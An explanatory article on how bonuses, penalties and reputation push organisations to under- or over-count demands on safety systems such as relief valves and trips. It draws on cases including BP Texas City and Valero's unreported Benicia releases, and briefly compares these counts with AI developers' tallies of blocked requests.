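# Incentives to suppress or inflate counts of safety system demands

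## What a demand on a safety system is and why it is counted

Plants that refine oil, make chemicals or store pressurised gas have safety systems that stay idle in normal operation and act only when the ordinary controls have failed. A *demand* is an occasion when conditions call for such a system to act, whether or not it works. Engineers count demands because a plant can go years without a serious accident, and its managers still need to know whether the danger is growing. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish similar-looking counts, such as the number of requests they blocked or accounts they banned.

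In both fields, managers, regulators and the public may judge an organisation by its own count of demands on its safety systems. A plant usually looks better when the count is low, while an AI developer can look better when it is high. Both have some freedom to choose what they count.

### From rising pressure to a lift

*Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2019), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' (IChemE) Safety Centre, gives the usual pressure margins for a vessel with a relief valve. A vessel rated at 10 bar, for example, typically runs at no more than 90% of that pressure, or 9 bar. Its relief valve opens at or below 10 bar. While the valve discharges, the pressure may keep rising to 110%, or 11 bar, and somewhat higher in a fire.

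Normally, a control loop keeps the vessel below 9 bar. A sensor measures the pressure, and a controller compares the reading with a target and opens or closes an outlet valve slightly. If the valve sticks and the pressure climbs to, say, 9.3 bar, an alarm sounds and an operator has a few minutes to respond. If the pressure keeps climbing, the *safety instrumented system*, whose sensors, logic and valves work independently of the control loop, shuts off the feed and the heating at perhaps 9.6 bar. Such a shutdown is called a *trip*.

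A trip can fail, or come too late to stop a chemical reaction already under way. If the pressure then reaches 10 bar, the gas pushes open a spring-loaded *relief valve*, which sends gas to a flare or vent until the pressure falls. Each opening is called a *lift* and requires neither electricity nor an operator.

This sequence contains two demands, one on the safety instrumented system and one on the relief valve. A demand is different from an activation. If the shutdown valve jams, there is a demand but no trip. A relief valve can also lift without a demand. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body set up by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), gives an example in its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), in which a relief valve with a frozen pilot (the small valve that controls the main one) opens at 30% of its set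 pressure.

### Why a successful activation is still a warning

CCPS treats the activation of a safety system as a sign that some other layer of protection was weak or had failed, even after a trip and a clean restart with no injury or leak, when an operator could fairly say that the safeguards worked. Travers (2016), in *Why a near-miss is never a leading indicator*, makes the same point with a storage tank. Its filling system should keep the liquid within the normal range without ever setting off the alarms. An alarm means that something has already gone wrong, even if nothing spills, and the alarm and the cut-off may not work the next time the tank overfills.

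For a safeguard that seldom has to act, engineers estimate the accident rate by multiplying the rate of demands by the probability that the safeguard fails when a demand comes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses this probability of failure on demand to rate safety systems that act no more than once a year. If a trip fails on one demand in 100 and there is no other safeguard, a plant with one demand every ten years can expect an accident about once in 1,000 years. If demands rise to one a year, the expected accident rate rises tenfold, to about one every 100 years, even though the trip is as reliable as before and may have worked every time.

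A lift can also do harm directly by releasing the material the vessel was supposed to hold. In *CSB Highlights Hazards of Emergency Discharges from Pressure Release Valves*, the occupational hygiene association AIHA reports on four incidents in which such discharges led to 19 deaths and more than 200 injuries. At a plant in Pasadena, Texas, a horizontal pipe discharged flammable ethylene near workers, some of whom had to jump from the second or third storey. In *Hazards Posed by Discharges from Emergency Pressure-Relief Systems*, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, describes another case in which a relief system at a BASF site discharged flammable chemicals into the plant, where they ignited and exploded.

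Lifts can also leave a valve leaking. AIChE's *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* describes a site where staff disabled relief valves that had leaked after earlier openings. They had also bypassed the automatic high-pressure shutdown, because the process material tended to solidify unless steam pressure kept it moving. When part of the power failed, the pressure rose with too few safeguards left to relieve it. AIChE (2019) dates the resulting explosion to July 5, 1999. The case shows why the definition of a demand includes occasions when the safeguard does not act. A disabled valve cannot lift, so a count of lifts alone would have fallen as the site lost protection, and the fall would have looked like an improvement.

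### The four tiers

Most refineries and petrochemical plants that sort such events do so with Recommended Practice 754, a standard from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil and gas trade association. API first published it in 2010, after the CSB had investigated the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and recommended common indicators. API (2026) announced the fourth edition in August 2026. The standard has four tiers:

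| Tier | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of primary containment (an unplanned release from the vessel or pipe meant to hold the material) with greater consequences | A death; an official evacuation of the neighbourhood; 500 kg of natural gas within an hour |
| 2 | Loss of primary containment with lesser consequences | An injury that needs more than first aid; 50 kg of natural gas within an hour |
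| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A trip; a lift; pressure outside the safe operating limits |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | Inspections done on time; training completed on schedule |

The gas quantities come from the third edition, of 2021, and the fourth changes some of the thresholds.

The tier of a relief valve lift depends on its consequences as well as the quantity released. In a worked example from CCPS, a relief valve releases 300 pounds of propane through a vent with no adverse consequences. That is above the Tier 2 threshold, but a relief valve discharge counts in Tier 1 or 2 only if it also has one of a few listed consequences, such as liquid raining out of the vent. This one has none, so it falls outside both tiers, and a company "may choose" to count it in Tier 3. If people on the site had been ordered to shelter indoors as more than a precaution, the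 same lift would be a Tier 2 event.

Tier 3 indicators help where releases are too rare to show whether safety is changing. In *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling*, a working paper for the CSB's inquiry into the 2010 Macondo blowout, Hopkins compares a site where releases go from one a year to two with a site where they go from 100 to 200. Both numbers double, but only the second change is good evidence that safety has become worse. If releases happen at random and average one a year, about a quarter of all years will have two or more. A site with so few releases has to look at how its safeguards and controls are performing instead, and counting demands is one way to do that.

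Specialists disagree about whether these events are leading or lagging indicators. API (2024) classes Tier 3 among the leading indicators, which signal trouble before an accident. Travers regards a near miss, an undesired event that could have caused harm under slightly different circumstances, as a lagging indicator because a control has already failed by the time it happens. CCPS sees no clear line between the two categories. Both seem to fit a lift, since it results from one failure and is a reason to expect others. The label matters less than whether the counts can support a comparison, and Tier 3 counts are weak for that purpose.

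### Reading a Tier 3 count

In a statement to the CSB, API (2012) explained why the standard does not precisely define Tier 3 indicators. Comparing companies requires precise definitions that everyone applies in the same way, and API wrote such definitions for Tiers 1 and 2. Safeguards vary too much between sites to do the same for Tier 3. One site does simple blending, while another runs reactions that give off great heat at extreme pressures. To conform to the standard, every company must use Tier 3 indicators, but each defines its own, and API's annual survey does not collect them. CCPS likewise considers Tier 3 indicators too specific to each facility for benchmarking. If one refinery has ten trips a year and another has five, those counts don't show which is safer.

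Comparisons of one site with its own past are also hard to interpret. CCPS advises companies to treat a large or growing number of near misses as a warning sign of something worse. But it adds that companies with a new near-miss programme have found an increase in reports, "at least initially", to be a good sign, because staff have become more alert and more willing to report. Serious releases may fall while near misses rise.

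Both readings are plausible, and a rising count alone does not show which is right. The second is easy to abuse. CCPS presents it as the experience of companies but gives no figures and does not say how long "initially" lasts, so a manager whose trips have doubled for bad reasons can use it as an excuse. CCPS suggests checking whether Tier 1 events remain few compared with those in Tiers 3 and 4, but at a single site Tier 1 events may be too rare for this check to settle much, for the reason Hopkins gives.

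### Blocked requests, flagged conversations and banned accounts

AI developers run safeguards that check users' requests and the system's answers before they are sent. A *blocked request* is one that a safeguard refuses or stops, although the exact definition varies between developers. A *flagged conversation* is one that software or a person marks for closer review, often without interrupting it. A *banned account* is one that the developer closes for breaking its rules. The blocked request is closest to a trip. A flag is more like an alarm, and a ban usually comes after the event and may follow one demand or hundreds.

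The comparison with pressure in a vessel is limited, and so are conclusions drawn from it, because many demands on AI safeguards come from people deliberately seeking something they know the developer forbids. Such a person can reword a blocked request and try again, so ten blocked requests may come from ten people or from one. The number of demands depends heavily on how many people try, which the developer only partly controls.

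A refinery would have to explain a large number of relief valve lifts, because a genuine lift is evidence that the plant's own control failed. But a blocked request may show only that someone attempted misuse and did not get an answer, so a developer can publish a large number of them with some pride.

### What stands between the demands and the record

Several steps separate the demands that occur from the number in a report. For plants and AI developers alike, the relation is:

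**recorded count = true demands × share detected × share classed as countable × share reported + false activations counted**

Each share applies to the demands that remain after the previous step. First, someone or something has to notice the demand. It then has to fit the definition, which can be narrow. CCPS, for example, excludes shutdown systems that protect only equipment and do nothing to prevent a release. Finally, someone has to record it. The last term covers activations that occur without a demand, such as the lift caused by the frozen pilot or a block on a harmless request. That term can be large for AI safeguards, because most requests are harmless and even a low error rate affects many of them.

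Detection also works differently in the two fields. If a plant's safeguard fails when it has to act, the result may be a release that people can see or smell. A harmful request that passes an AI safeguard unnoticed may not be counted, so a weaker safeguard can produce a lower count.

The following example uses invented figures for one plant over two years, with no false activations:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
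|---|---|---|
| True demands | 40 | 60 |
| Share detected | 90% | 90% |
| Share classed as countable | 50% | 30% |
| Share reported | 80% | 80% |
| Recorded count | about 14 | about 13 |

Demands rose by half, but the recorded number fell by a tenth. Under the first year's classification, the second year's count would have been about 22. An engineer could change the classification without lying, by deciding, perhaps with good arguments, that a group of trips protects only equipment.

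The three shares multiply to 36% in the first year and about 22% in the second. If the combined share had stayed at 36%, the plant would still have left most demands unrecorded, but the recorded count would have risen by half, as the demands did. A steady share therefore matters more than a complete count for following a trend. When demands rise by half, the recorded count falls if the combined share drops by more than a third.

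The same relation explains the good sign that CCPS describes. Suppose demands stay at 40 and the first two shares stay at 90% and 50%, but a new programme raises the share reported from 40% to 80%. The recorded count doubles from about 7 to about 14, although the plant is no more dangerous than before.

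## What happens to a count once pay, penalties or reputation depend on it

A recorded count depends on the people who detect, classify and report demands, and many of them work for managers whose performance the count is supposed to measure. If a low count brings a manager a bonus, fewer questions from the regulator or a better reputation, the manager can lower it by preventing demands or by leaving more of them unrecorded.

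### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate their own programmes, formulated what is now called *Campbell's law*. It states that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it tends to distort the activity it is meant to monitor.

One of Campbell's examples comes from police departments whose superiors judged them by the proportion of crimes they solved. Some did not record a complaint until they had solved the crime. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to earlier unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, many they had not committed. These confessions distorted both the statistics and the sentencing.

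The same pressure can inflate a count. During the Vietnam War, the US military introduced the "body count" because earlier estimates of enemy casualties were unbelievably high. Commanders then judged units by this count, and having bodies to count became a military goal. Campbell took such cases seriously but considered the evidence mostly anecdotal.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, reached a similar conclusion from monetary policy. He wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control (quoted in Takeda and Ueda). The popular version of *Goodhart's law*, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

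Goodhart's law began as a joke in a footnote, as Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997), but it was based on a real episode. In 1970 economists at the Bank of England found a stable relation in Britain between the money supply, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding to argue that it could drop its direct limits on bank lending and rely on interest rates instead, and it did so in 1971. Banks then competed for deposits by offering much better rates, and some customers may have profited by borrowing money and depositing it again. In 1972 and 1973 the money supply grew far faster than the old relation predicted. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, while Goodhart attributes much of the excess growth to the new competition between banks.

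On Goodhart's account, a measure can become unreliable without anyone falsifying a figure, and this can happen to safety counts. If operators learn to shut a unit down by hand just before the automatic trip would act, every entry in the trip log may be accurate, but a fall in trips no longer means that the plant loses control less often. Campbell's law also covers this case, as well as the simpler one in which someone leaves trips out of the log.

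### A manager with two ways to lower the count

Neither law indicates how large a reward must be before it does harm, but an economic model can help. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. A stronger reward for one task can draw effort away from the rest. This can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and employees who respond strongly to incentives.

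A much simplified version, with invented figures, shows how this could work in a plant. A manager has 60 working days a year to reduce the number of recorded demands. Without that work there would be 40 demands, all recorded. Preventing one takes ten days, for example to find and repair a control valve that sticks. Building a case for not counting one takes only two days, and the manager could do this for 20 of the 40.

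The manager cares about safety and values each prevented demand as much as $1,000 of income. The manager also dislikes tampering with the record, and would want $600 for each event to make up for it. The company pays a bonus of *r* dollars for every event by which the recorded count falls below 40. To the manager, a day's work is then worth:

- **on prevention:** (1,000 + *r*) ÷ 10 dollars
- **on the record:** (*r* − 600) ÷ 2 dollars

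At a bonus of $1,000, a day spent on prevention and a day spent on the record are each worth $200. With a smaller bonus, the manager spends all 60 days on prevention. With a larger one, the manager works on the record first and turns to prevention only after using up the 20 arguable events.

| Bonus per event | Value of a day on prevention | Value of a day on the record | Demands that occur | Recorded count |
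|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | −$300 | 34 | 34 |
| $500 | $150 | −$50 | 34 | 34 |
| $2,000 | $300 | $700 | 38 | 18 |

With the $2,000 bonus, the recorded count is 47% lower than with no bonus, but four more demands occur. The company pays the manager $44,000 for this result.

The example fixes the manager's total effort at 60 days, so it leaves out the usual argument for a bonus, which is that it makes people work harder. If the $2,000 bonus led the manager to put in 100 days, the manager would spend 40 of them on the record and 60 on prevention. The plant would then have 34 demands, the same as with no bonus. The bonus would make the plant safer only if the manager worked more than 100 days.

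The bonus at which the manager switches depends heavily on how unpleasant the manager finds altering the record. If leaving events out doesn't trouble the manager, the $600 falls to zero and the manager switches at $250. If it feels like fraud and the manager would want $3,000 for each event omitted, the manager switches at $4,000. If disputing an event took longer than preventing one, no bonus of this kind would make the manager switch.

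A fine for each recorded event, or an awkward meeting with the chief executive, would have the same effect as a financial reward if the manager were equally keen to avoid it.

### The bonus scheme at Texas City

The model also applies when the bonus omits the neglected task altogether, as it did at BP's Texas City refinery before the March 2005 explosion that killed 15 workers. According to the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), "cost leadership" determined 50% of the workforce bonus and safety 10%. In 2003–2004 the scheme's only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries and illnesses, which excludes deaths. Senior managers' separate contracts typically gave health, safety and the environment less than 20% of the weighting. Neither the workforce scheme nor these contracts covered *process safety*, the prevention of releases, fires and explosions.

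The bonus scheme used the refinery's injury rate, which was a third of the industry average. In July 2004, the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" rate to a visiting BP executive. Three workers died at the site that year, yet BP increased the site's bonuses. Losses of containment, which BP tracked but did not tie to bonuses, rose by 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

In *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009), Andrew Hopkins suggests that a bonus is also a form of praise, and that managers respond to praise as well as to money. This may explain how a 10% share of a bonus could have much influence. Hopkins concludes that the scheme seemed to have reduced reported injuries. That is plausible, but some of the reduction may have come from the refinery's large programme to correct unsafe behaviour, which included 48,000 observations of people at work in 2004.

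Underreporting may also explain part of the low injury rate. After a furnace fire in March 2004, BP's own investigators wrote that the site's incentives "may encourage hiding mistakes", and a site plan from March 2005 listed unreported incidents among the main risks. Neither document gives the number of unreported incidents, so it is impossible to tell how much underreporting lowered the rate.

The rise in losses of containment is easier to believe. Staff had no bonus to protect by hiding releases. Better reporting could have contributed to the rise, but the refinery's equipment was also out of service more often. Texas City is therefore stronger evidence that a bonus can lead managers to neglect what it doesn't measure than that it leads them to falsify the counts it depends on. Consultants who surveyed the site shortly before the explosion said managers neglected equipment because injuries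 counted for or against them "on their current watch", while the consequences of saving money on equipment might come later, under someone else.

### Whether to tie pay to process safety

After the explosion, an independent panel under the former US Secretary of State James Baker reviewed safety at BP's American refineries. The Baker Panel recommended that a significant proportion of the pay of refinery managers and supervisors, and of the variable pay of other workers, depend on meeting process safety goals.

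Hopkins agrees in principle, but warns that any reward for an indicator also encourages people to manage the indicator instead of the danger it is meant to track. Hopkins sees the greatest risk in counts of safety activities, such as the number of people trained, because a manager can in good conscience train more people by shortening the course. Counts of failures, especially equipment failures, are harder to distort because understating them "requires some element of dishonesty".

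The Texas City refinery is a partial test of the point about activities. It tracked the percentage of process safety action items, such as repairs recommended after an audit, that staff had completed. The CSB reports that this rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. The manager responsible for process safety linked the fall to the measure's removal from the bonus formula in 2003.

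This supports the Baker Panel's side, since it suggests that pay had been getting hazards fixed. But Hopkins cites closing action items as an example of something people can do faster by doing it badly. Some of the items behind the 95% may have been closed only on paper, in which case the site lost less than the figures suggest when it stopped paying for them. The completion rates fit both explanations, so someone would have to check whether the repairs from the bonus years had worked to choose between them.

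The point about failures holds best where an instrument records the event and nobody has to interpret it. In the model, the need to lie raises the price of altering the record, perhaps from $600 to $3,000 an event. But many failures require interpretation. Hopkins notes that even a fire needs a careful definition. The Baker Panel's definition includes a short circuit in a 120-volt switch but not a fire in an office rubbish bin. A manager could honestly decide some cases between those two either way, and a bonus gives the manager a reason to decide them all the same way. For such a count, the price of altering the record may be close to zero, as it is for a shortened training course.

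The dishonesty of misreporting does not always deter it, as English ambulance services showed in the early 2000s. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes a target that required them to reach 75% of life-threatening emergency calls within eight minutes. For years some services managed only about 40%. The government then made the target a key part of its published star ratings, and chief executives could lose their jobs over a poor rating. By the end of the 2002–03 rating year, even the worst service recorded nearly 70%.

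Inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In an unaltered record, the number of calls declines unevenly but gradually as response times get longer. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had moved calls from just above the limit to just below it. The inspectors did not find such evidence at the other two thirds, so these changes can explain only part of the improvement, and many patients probably did get help sooner.

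A late ambulance is a failure that a clock can measure, so a count of late ambulances should have been the kind that Hopkins considers relatively safe. But the reward was strong enough to overcome people's reluctance to falsify it. The inspectors could detect the changes because they had the time of each call. When a plant publishes only its yearly number of trips, outsiders have no such pattern to examine.

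Hopkins proposes relying less on counts and giving senior managers personal goals for matters within their control. Their superiors would judge the results without needing a number. For example, a personnel manager with little influence over gas leaks could have the goal of keeping safety-critical jobs properly staffed. This makes it harder to earn a bonus by adjusting a statistic, but it makes the bonus depend on how well the superior understands the work. When an activity measure shows poor results, Hopkins would first find out why, since the staff may lack resources.

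### What companies did next

Many companies in hazardous industries have since added process safety to their bonus schemes. Hopkins and Maslen, in *Risky Rewards*, studied 11 oil, gas, petrochemical and mining companies through documents and interviews with the senior people who knew the schemes best. They also asked some senior managers how they responded to the incentives. They chose the companies to cover a range of arrangements rather than at random. Such interviews are good evidence of how a scheme is supposed to work and what managers think of it, but weaker evidence of whether it made a plant safer or its records less accurate.

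BP later changed course, and in 2012 safety made up 30% of its top executives' annual bonuses, the highest share Hopkins and Maslen had seen. The measures included losses of containment as well as injuries. This gave executives a reason to care about the kind of event that had risen by half at Texas City, but also a reason to want a low count. The Texas City figures are fairly credible partly because nobody was paid to reduce them, and BP's later figures lack that advantage.

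Injury bonuses provide a precedent for concern. Hopkins and Maslen write that these bonuses have led to under-reporting, sometimes through direct pressure and sometimes through elaborate ways of classifying injuries so that they do not affect the bonus. At least one company in their study decided to abandon parts of its bonus system, having adopted the writer Daniel Pink's argument that people respond more to satisfaction in their work than to money. It planned instead to win people over to its objectives through conversations started by the chief executive and passed down through the organisation. Hopkins and Maslen doubt that the research behind Pink's argument applies directly to company bonuses, because much of it ignores the praise or criticism that a bonus conveys.

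Removing the bonus would leave other pressures in place. Mazri (2021), in *You don't manage what you don't measure*, points out that people may avoid reporting an incident because they expect a sanction, extra work or a reputation for incompetence. They may also alter data to meet the reporting system's objectives, or ignore a serious problem because the system has no place for it.

Regulators can add to the pressure. Whewell (2012), in *Performance Indicators in major hazard industries*, says Britain's offshore regulator compared companies by their larger hydrocarbon releases and told each one where it stood. Inspectors also compared how much safety-critical maintenance was overdue, and put pressure on the poor performers. Whewell thinks such comparisons drive improvement, but warns that data often reach senior managers in a form that meets their expectation that all is well. Where a company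 marks its indicators red, amber or green, staff may start to think everything should be green.

Whewell advises treating a record that looks too perfect with caution and rewarding people for honest reports, even when the news is bad. That would make hiding a demand less attractive. But if the reward depended on the number of reports, staff could earn more by reporting trivial events, and a rising count would again be hard to interpret.

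## Relief valve lifts and trips that are never reported

A manager who wants a lower count can dispute how a reported event is classified, but there is no need to if nobody reports the event, and outsiders may never hear of it. Regulators say relief devices at a refinery in Benicia, California, released gas 102 times without a report. They found out only because they were investigating something else.

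The Benicia case is about what a refinery tells its regulator. A review of BP's American refineries after the Texas City explosion produced detailed evidence on what operators tell their own managers.

### A rule that makes the second lift expensive

The Bay Area Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution around San Francisco. It requires refineries and chemical plants to report, by the next working day, any release of more than 10 pounds (4.5 kg) of pollutants from a relief device. If a device that handles organic compounds has two such releases within five calendar years, the plant must, within one year of the second release, connect it to a system that recovers or disposes of the gas, such as a flare.

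The rule exists to limit air pollution, so a plant does not have to report a lift that releases only steam or pure hydrogen. Such a lift is still just as much a sign that the plant has lost control of the pressure.

Reporting a first release takes little more than paperwork, but it starts the five-year period, and reporting a second can commit the plant to a construction project. A plant could therefore save money by leaving either one unreported.

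A plant may also fail to report a release because it does not know that a device has opened. In the district's *Public Workshop Notice* (2005), staff wrote that many plants could not detect every reportable release or determine its size. At that time, refineries did not have to install an indicator, which shows that a device has opened, until after a first release. The district then tightened the rule, requiring refineries to list the covered devices in 2006 and to show in 2007 that each one had monitoring able to detect a release.

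### The missing lifts at Benicia

The oil company Valero bought the Benicia refinery in 2000. Several of the refinery's processes need hydrogen, which comes from two sources. One produces fairly pure hydrogen, while the other's is mixed with organic compounds, including benzene, which causes cancer. The two streams join before the gas travels around the refinery, so some relief devices on the hydrogen system release benzene when they lift.

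The California Air Resources Board's *Settlement Agreement* with Valero and the district, signed in October 2024, sets out the regulators' allegations. Valero left 27 relief devices on the hydrogen system out of the reports it filed for the 2006 and 2007 deadlines. Between 2010 and 2021, devices on that system had 102 reportable releases, or eight to nine a year, and Valero reported none of them. Eight devices had released gas often enough that Valero should have connected them to a recovery or disposal system, and they released gas at least 55 more times after the deadlines for doing so. Some of those 55 releases are probably also among the 102.

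The device numbers in the agreement show that all eight were among the 27 that Valero had left out of its reports. An official who checked the district's files would have found no sign that these devices existed, so the absence of lift reports from them could not have looked suspicious.

The case began with a 2019 inspection that found unreported emissions from the main vent of the refinery's hydrogen system, through which the refinery regularly released surplus gas (Bay Area Air Quality Management District, 2022). The relief devices came up in the wider investigation that followed. According to the Bay Area Air Quality Management District (2023), the missing pollution controls had not been discovered earlier because Valero had failed to report the devices' releases for over ten years.

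In August 2021 the district asked Valero for data on releases from the 27 devices. It considered the answers incomplete and issued two notices of violation. On September 14, 2022, it received a response that it accepted as complete. Two days later, it issued notices for the 102 unreported releases and the eight unconnected devices.

The timing suggests that the district counted the releases from Valero's own data. If so, the refinery had the information needed to report them. Its staff may not have recognised each release when it happened, though, because an engineer could have identified the releases years later from stored pressure readings.

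In August 2023 the district announced that it would seek an order requiring Valero to control the eight devices. Valero reported that it had connected all of them to the flare by September 25, less than seven weeks later, though it may have begun the work before the announcement.

### Valero's position and the penalty

Valero agreed to pay $81,962,602. It did not admit liability or accept the allegations, and the agreement says that it settled to avoid litigation.

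Valero said in a public statement, quoted in CBS News' *Valero Refining Company fined record $82 million for history of toxic releases*, that it had worked closely with the district to reduce emissions from the hydrogen vent well before the settlement. It also cited the district's modelling, in which people could have been exposed to levels with short-term health effects in only two of 43,710 hours. The district replied that Valero was ignoring long-term effects and the harm from additional smog. In the quoted passages, Valero does not explain why the lifts went unreported.

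The penalty also covers much more than the lifts. The regulators accused Valero of illegal emissions from its vents since 2003, and the district put the total at 8,400 tons of organic compounds. The regulators also alleged that Valero had failed to inspect 8,218 valves, pipes and other parts for leaks, had run vents without permits and had filed incomplete annual statements of compliance. The parties did not set the amount per violation, so dividing the penalty by the 102 unreported releases, which gives about $800,000 each, does not measure the penalty for failing to report a release.

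The agreement also does not establish why Valero did not report the lifts. Under California law, a company can owe penalties for such violations whatever its intentions, although the maximum is higher for deliberate ones, so the regulators could bring their case without showing a motive.

One possible innocent explanation is that staff believed a rule about organic compounds did not apply to equipment that carried hydrogen. The agreement requires Valero to train its supervisors, operators and engineers in the district's rules, which would make sense if some of them had misunderstood the rules. But Valero must have known the rule existed, since it filed the reports due in 2006 and 2007. The district also sent refineries a *Compliance Advisory* (2007) about the new requirements.

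According to CBS News, district officials said that the refinery's managers had known of problems with the hydrogen system since at least 2003. If that is true, a simple misunderstanding is less likely. But the managers could have known that a vent emitted too much gas without deciding to withhold reports of relief device lifts. Valero had a financial reason to stay silent, but the public record does not show that anyone acted on it.

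In a separate settlement involving the refinery, the EPA, the national environmental regulator, said that Valero had failed to report releases of hazardous substances immediately. Valero agreed to change its reporting policies and to modify several relief valves.

### When silence is cheaper

A calculation with invented figures shows how strong such a financial reason can be. Suppose a relief valve has lifted for the second time in five years. If the plant reports the lift, it must spend $5 million to connect the valve to a flare. If it does not report the lift and the regulator finds out, it pays the same $5 million plus $15 million in penalties and legal costs, for a total of $20 million.

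If the chance of discovery is *p*, not reporting costs the plant *p* × $20 million on average. This is less than $5 million whenever *p* is below 25%.

| Chance of discovery | Average cost of silence | Cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 million | $5 million |
| 25% | $5 million | $5 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $5 million |

Silence is more attractive when discovery is delayed. If the regulator finds out only after ten years and the plant can earn 7% a year on its money, the $20 million is equivalent to about $10.2 million today. Silence is then cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above 49%.

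Hiding earlier lifts also raises the expected cost of reporting a new one. Suppose a plant has hidden several lifts, and reporting the latest would prompt the regulator to go through its old records. If there is a 50% chance that the regulator then finds the hidden lifts and imposes the $15 million, reporting costs $12.5 million on average instead of $5 million. Even with no delay, silence is now cheaper as long as the chance of discovery is below 62.5%. A new manager who wants to report lifts may face this calculation because earlier managers hid them.

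Regulators can reduce this problem by penalizing companies less when they report their own violations. Under the Valero agreement, the regulators will not demand the agreed penalties for a future breach of its terms if Valero reports the breach in writing within seven days of identifying it and corrects it within 30 days of its start.

Regulators can also raise the penalty, but it has to be very large if discovery is unlikely. In the example, with a 5% chance of discovery, silence is cheaper unless discovery costs more than $100 million. The Benicia penalty, the largest the district had ever imposed, was below that amount even though it covered two decades of alleged violations of many kinds. According to the agreement, the regulators set it high enough to deter violations and to remove any economic benefit from them. Removing the benefit is not enough to deter a company that considers only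 money, because the company keeps the benefit whenever nobody discovers the violation.

The calculation treats the plant as a single decision-maker that cares only about cost. Many people report a lift because the law requires it or because they want the cause fixed. A manager who expects to change jobs before an investigation may give little weight to the $20 million. The operator who sees the valve open pays for neither the flare connection nor the penalty, so must have other reasons for staying silent.

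### What workers told the Baker Panel

The Baker Panel collected evidence on those reasons at BP's five American refineries. According to The Independent's article *BP*, panel members interviewed more than 700 BP employees, from hourly workers to the chief executive. The panel also surveyed employees and contractors and examined the refineries' incident figures. It concluded that BP's system for managing process safety "likely results in under reporting of incidents and near misses" at all five sites.

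The panel considers the activation of a relief valve or an interlock (an automatic device that trips equipment) to be a near miss. But in its interviews and survey, the panel asked about incidents and near misses in general, and its figures do not list lifts and trips separately. Its evidence therefore explains why workers might not report a lift, but doesn't show how many lifts went unreported.

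Many hourly workers at Texas City and Toledo, and a smaller number at Whiting, said colleagues sometimes did not report events because they feared the consequences. They said people who raised concerns could get a reputation as troublemakers and be given less attractive work. Some said the reason was that the refinery would do nothing about a report. Several managers at Texas City acknowledged that workers had stopped raising concerns because they believed nothing they said mattered.

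Fear of punishment and the belief that reporting changes nothing call for different remedies. A promise not to punish people who report may help with the fear, but it does nothing for a worker who has reported the same faulty valve three times and seen no repair.

The survey results for operators, the people most likely to notice a lift or a trip, were as follows:

| Refinery | Agreed that workers "don't bother" to report minor events | Disagreed that managers care more about correcting hazards than blaming people | Disagreed that process safety issues are thoroughly investigated |
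|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | 18% | 7% | 3% |
| Carson | 35% | 16% | 12% |
| Whiting | 37% | 25% | 13% |
| Toledo | 44% | 50% | 36% |
| Texas City | 47% | 46% | 27% |

At refineries where more operators expected blame, more also thought minor events went unreported. This fits the interviews, but five refineries are a small sample, and workers who distrust their managers may answer every question more negatively. The first question asked what workers in general do, so the answers are opinions about colleagues and do not measure how many events went unreported.

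Fear of blame cannot fully explain underreporting. At each refinery, between 56% and 61% of contractors agreed that workers did not bother to report minor events, but no more than 15% thought that managers cared more about blame than about hazards. Among operators at Carson, those who saw underreporting also outnumbered those who expected blame by more than two to one. Workers at these refineries may have thought that minor events were not worth the trouble of reporting.

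BP made reporting harder than it had to be. Many workers told the panel that the company's incident-reporting software was hard to use, and some did not have regular access to a computer. Some refineries used the software only for major incidents, while others used it for any safety concern, so workers could reasonably disagree about what belonged in it. The panel's broader evidence on workload covered understaffing, long overtime and many company initiatives, which brought their own paperwork, but the panel did not list any of these among the reasons for missing reports.

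BP also had a confidential telephone line, which received two process safety concerns from the American refineries in 2005 and four in the first nine months of 2006. Most of the hourly workers the panel interviewed had never heard of it. Others knew about it but doubted it would protect their identity. A manager who saw only the number of calls could have concluded that workers had few concerns.

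### Events that seem too ordinary to report

Some workers did not report events because they saw nothing unusual in them. Several small fires broke out at Texas City while BP's investigators were there after the explosion. Employees seemed unconcerned and regarded fires as a "fact of life", and no one formally reported or investigated them. At Toledo, an employee described a small fire in an email as a "non-event type of fire" and did not know whether anyone had entered it in the reporting system. Both examples are fires rather than lifts or trips, but people can similarly get used to a relief valve that opens often.

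The panel thought that poor training contributed. An operator who knows the reporting rules but not why a pressure limit exists may not realise that exceeding the limit was a near miss and that the rules apply.

Some relief valves at Whiting had a *rupture disk* underneath, a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure and lets the gas reach the valve. There should be no pressure between the disk and the valve, because pressure there can stop the disk from bursting when it should. In 2006 the panel's consultants found pressure in this space on several valves. Operators had logged higher pressure than intended at seven of eight such assemblies in the previous two years.

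The operators had therefore noticed the problem and written it down, but the warning went unheeded without anyone needing to hide it. BP's own investigation found that staff had not followed the procedure for turning such readings into repair orders, and that managers had put off changes to the relief system because they thought it gave enough protection.

### A warning from BP's auditors

In 2004 BP's internal auditors warned that the company's refining and marketing business relied too heavily on measures of outcomes, so that managers stepped in only after something had gone wrong. The auditors wrote that this could drive "reporting underground". The business's managers agreed that they should not rely on outcome measures alone.

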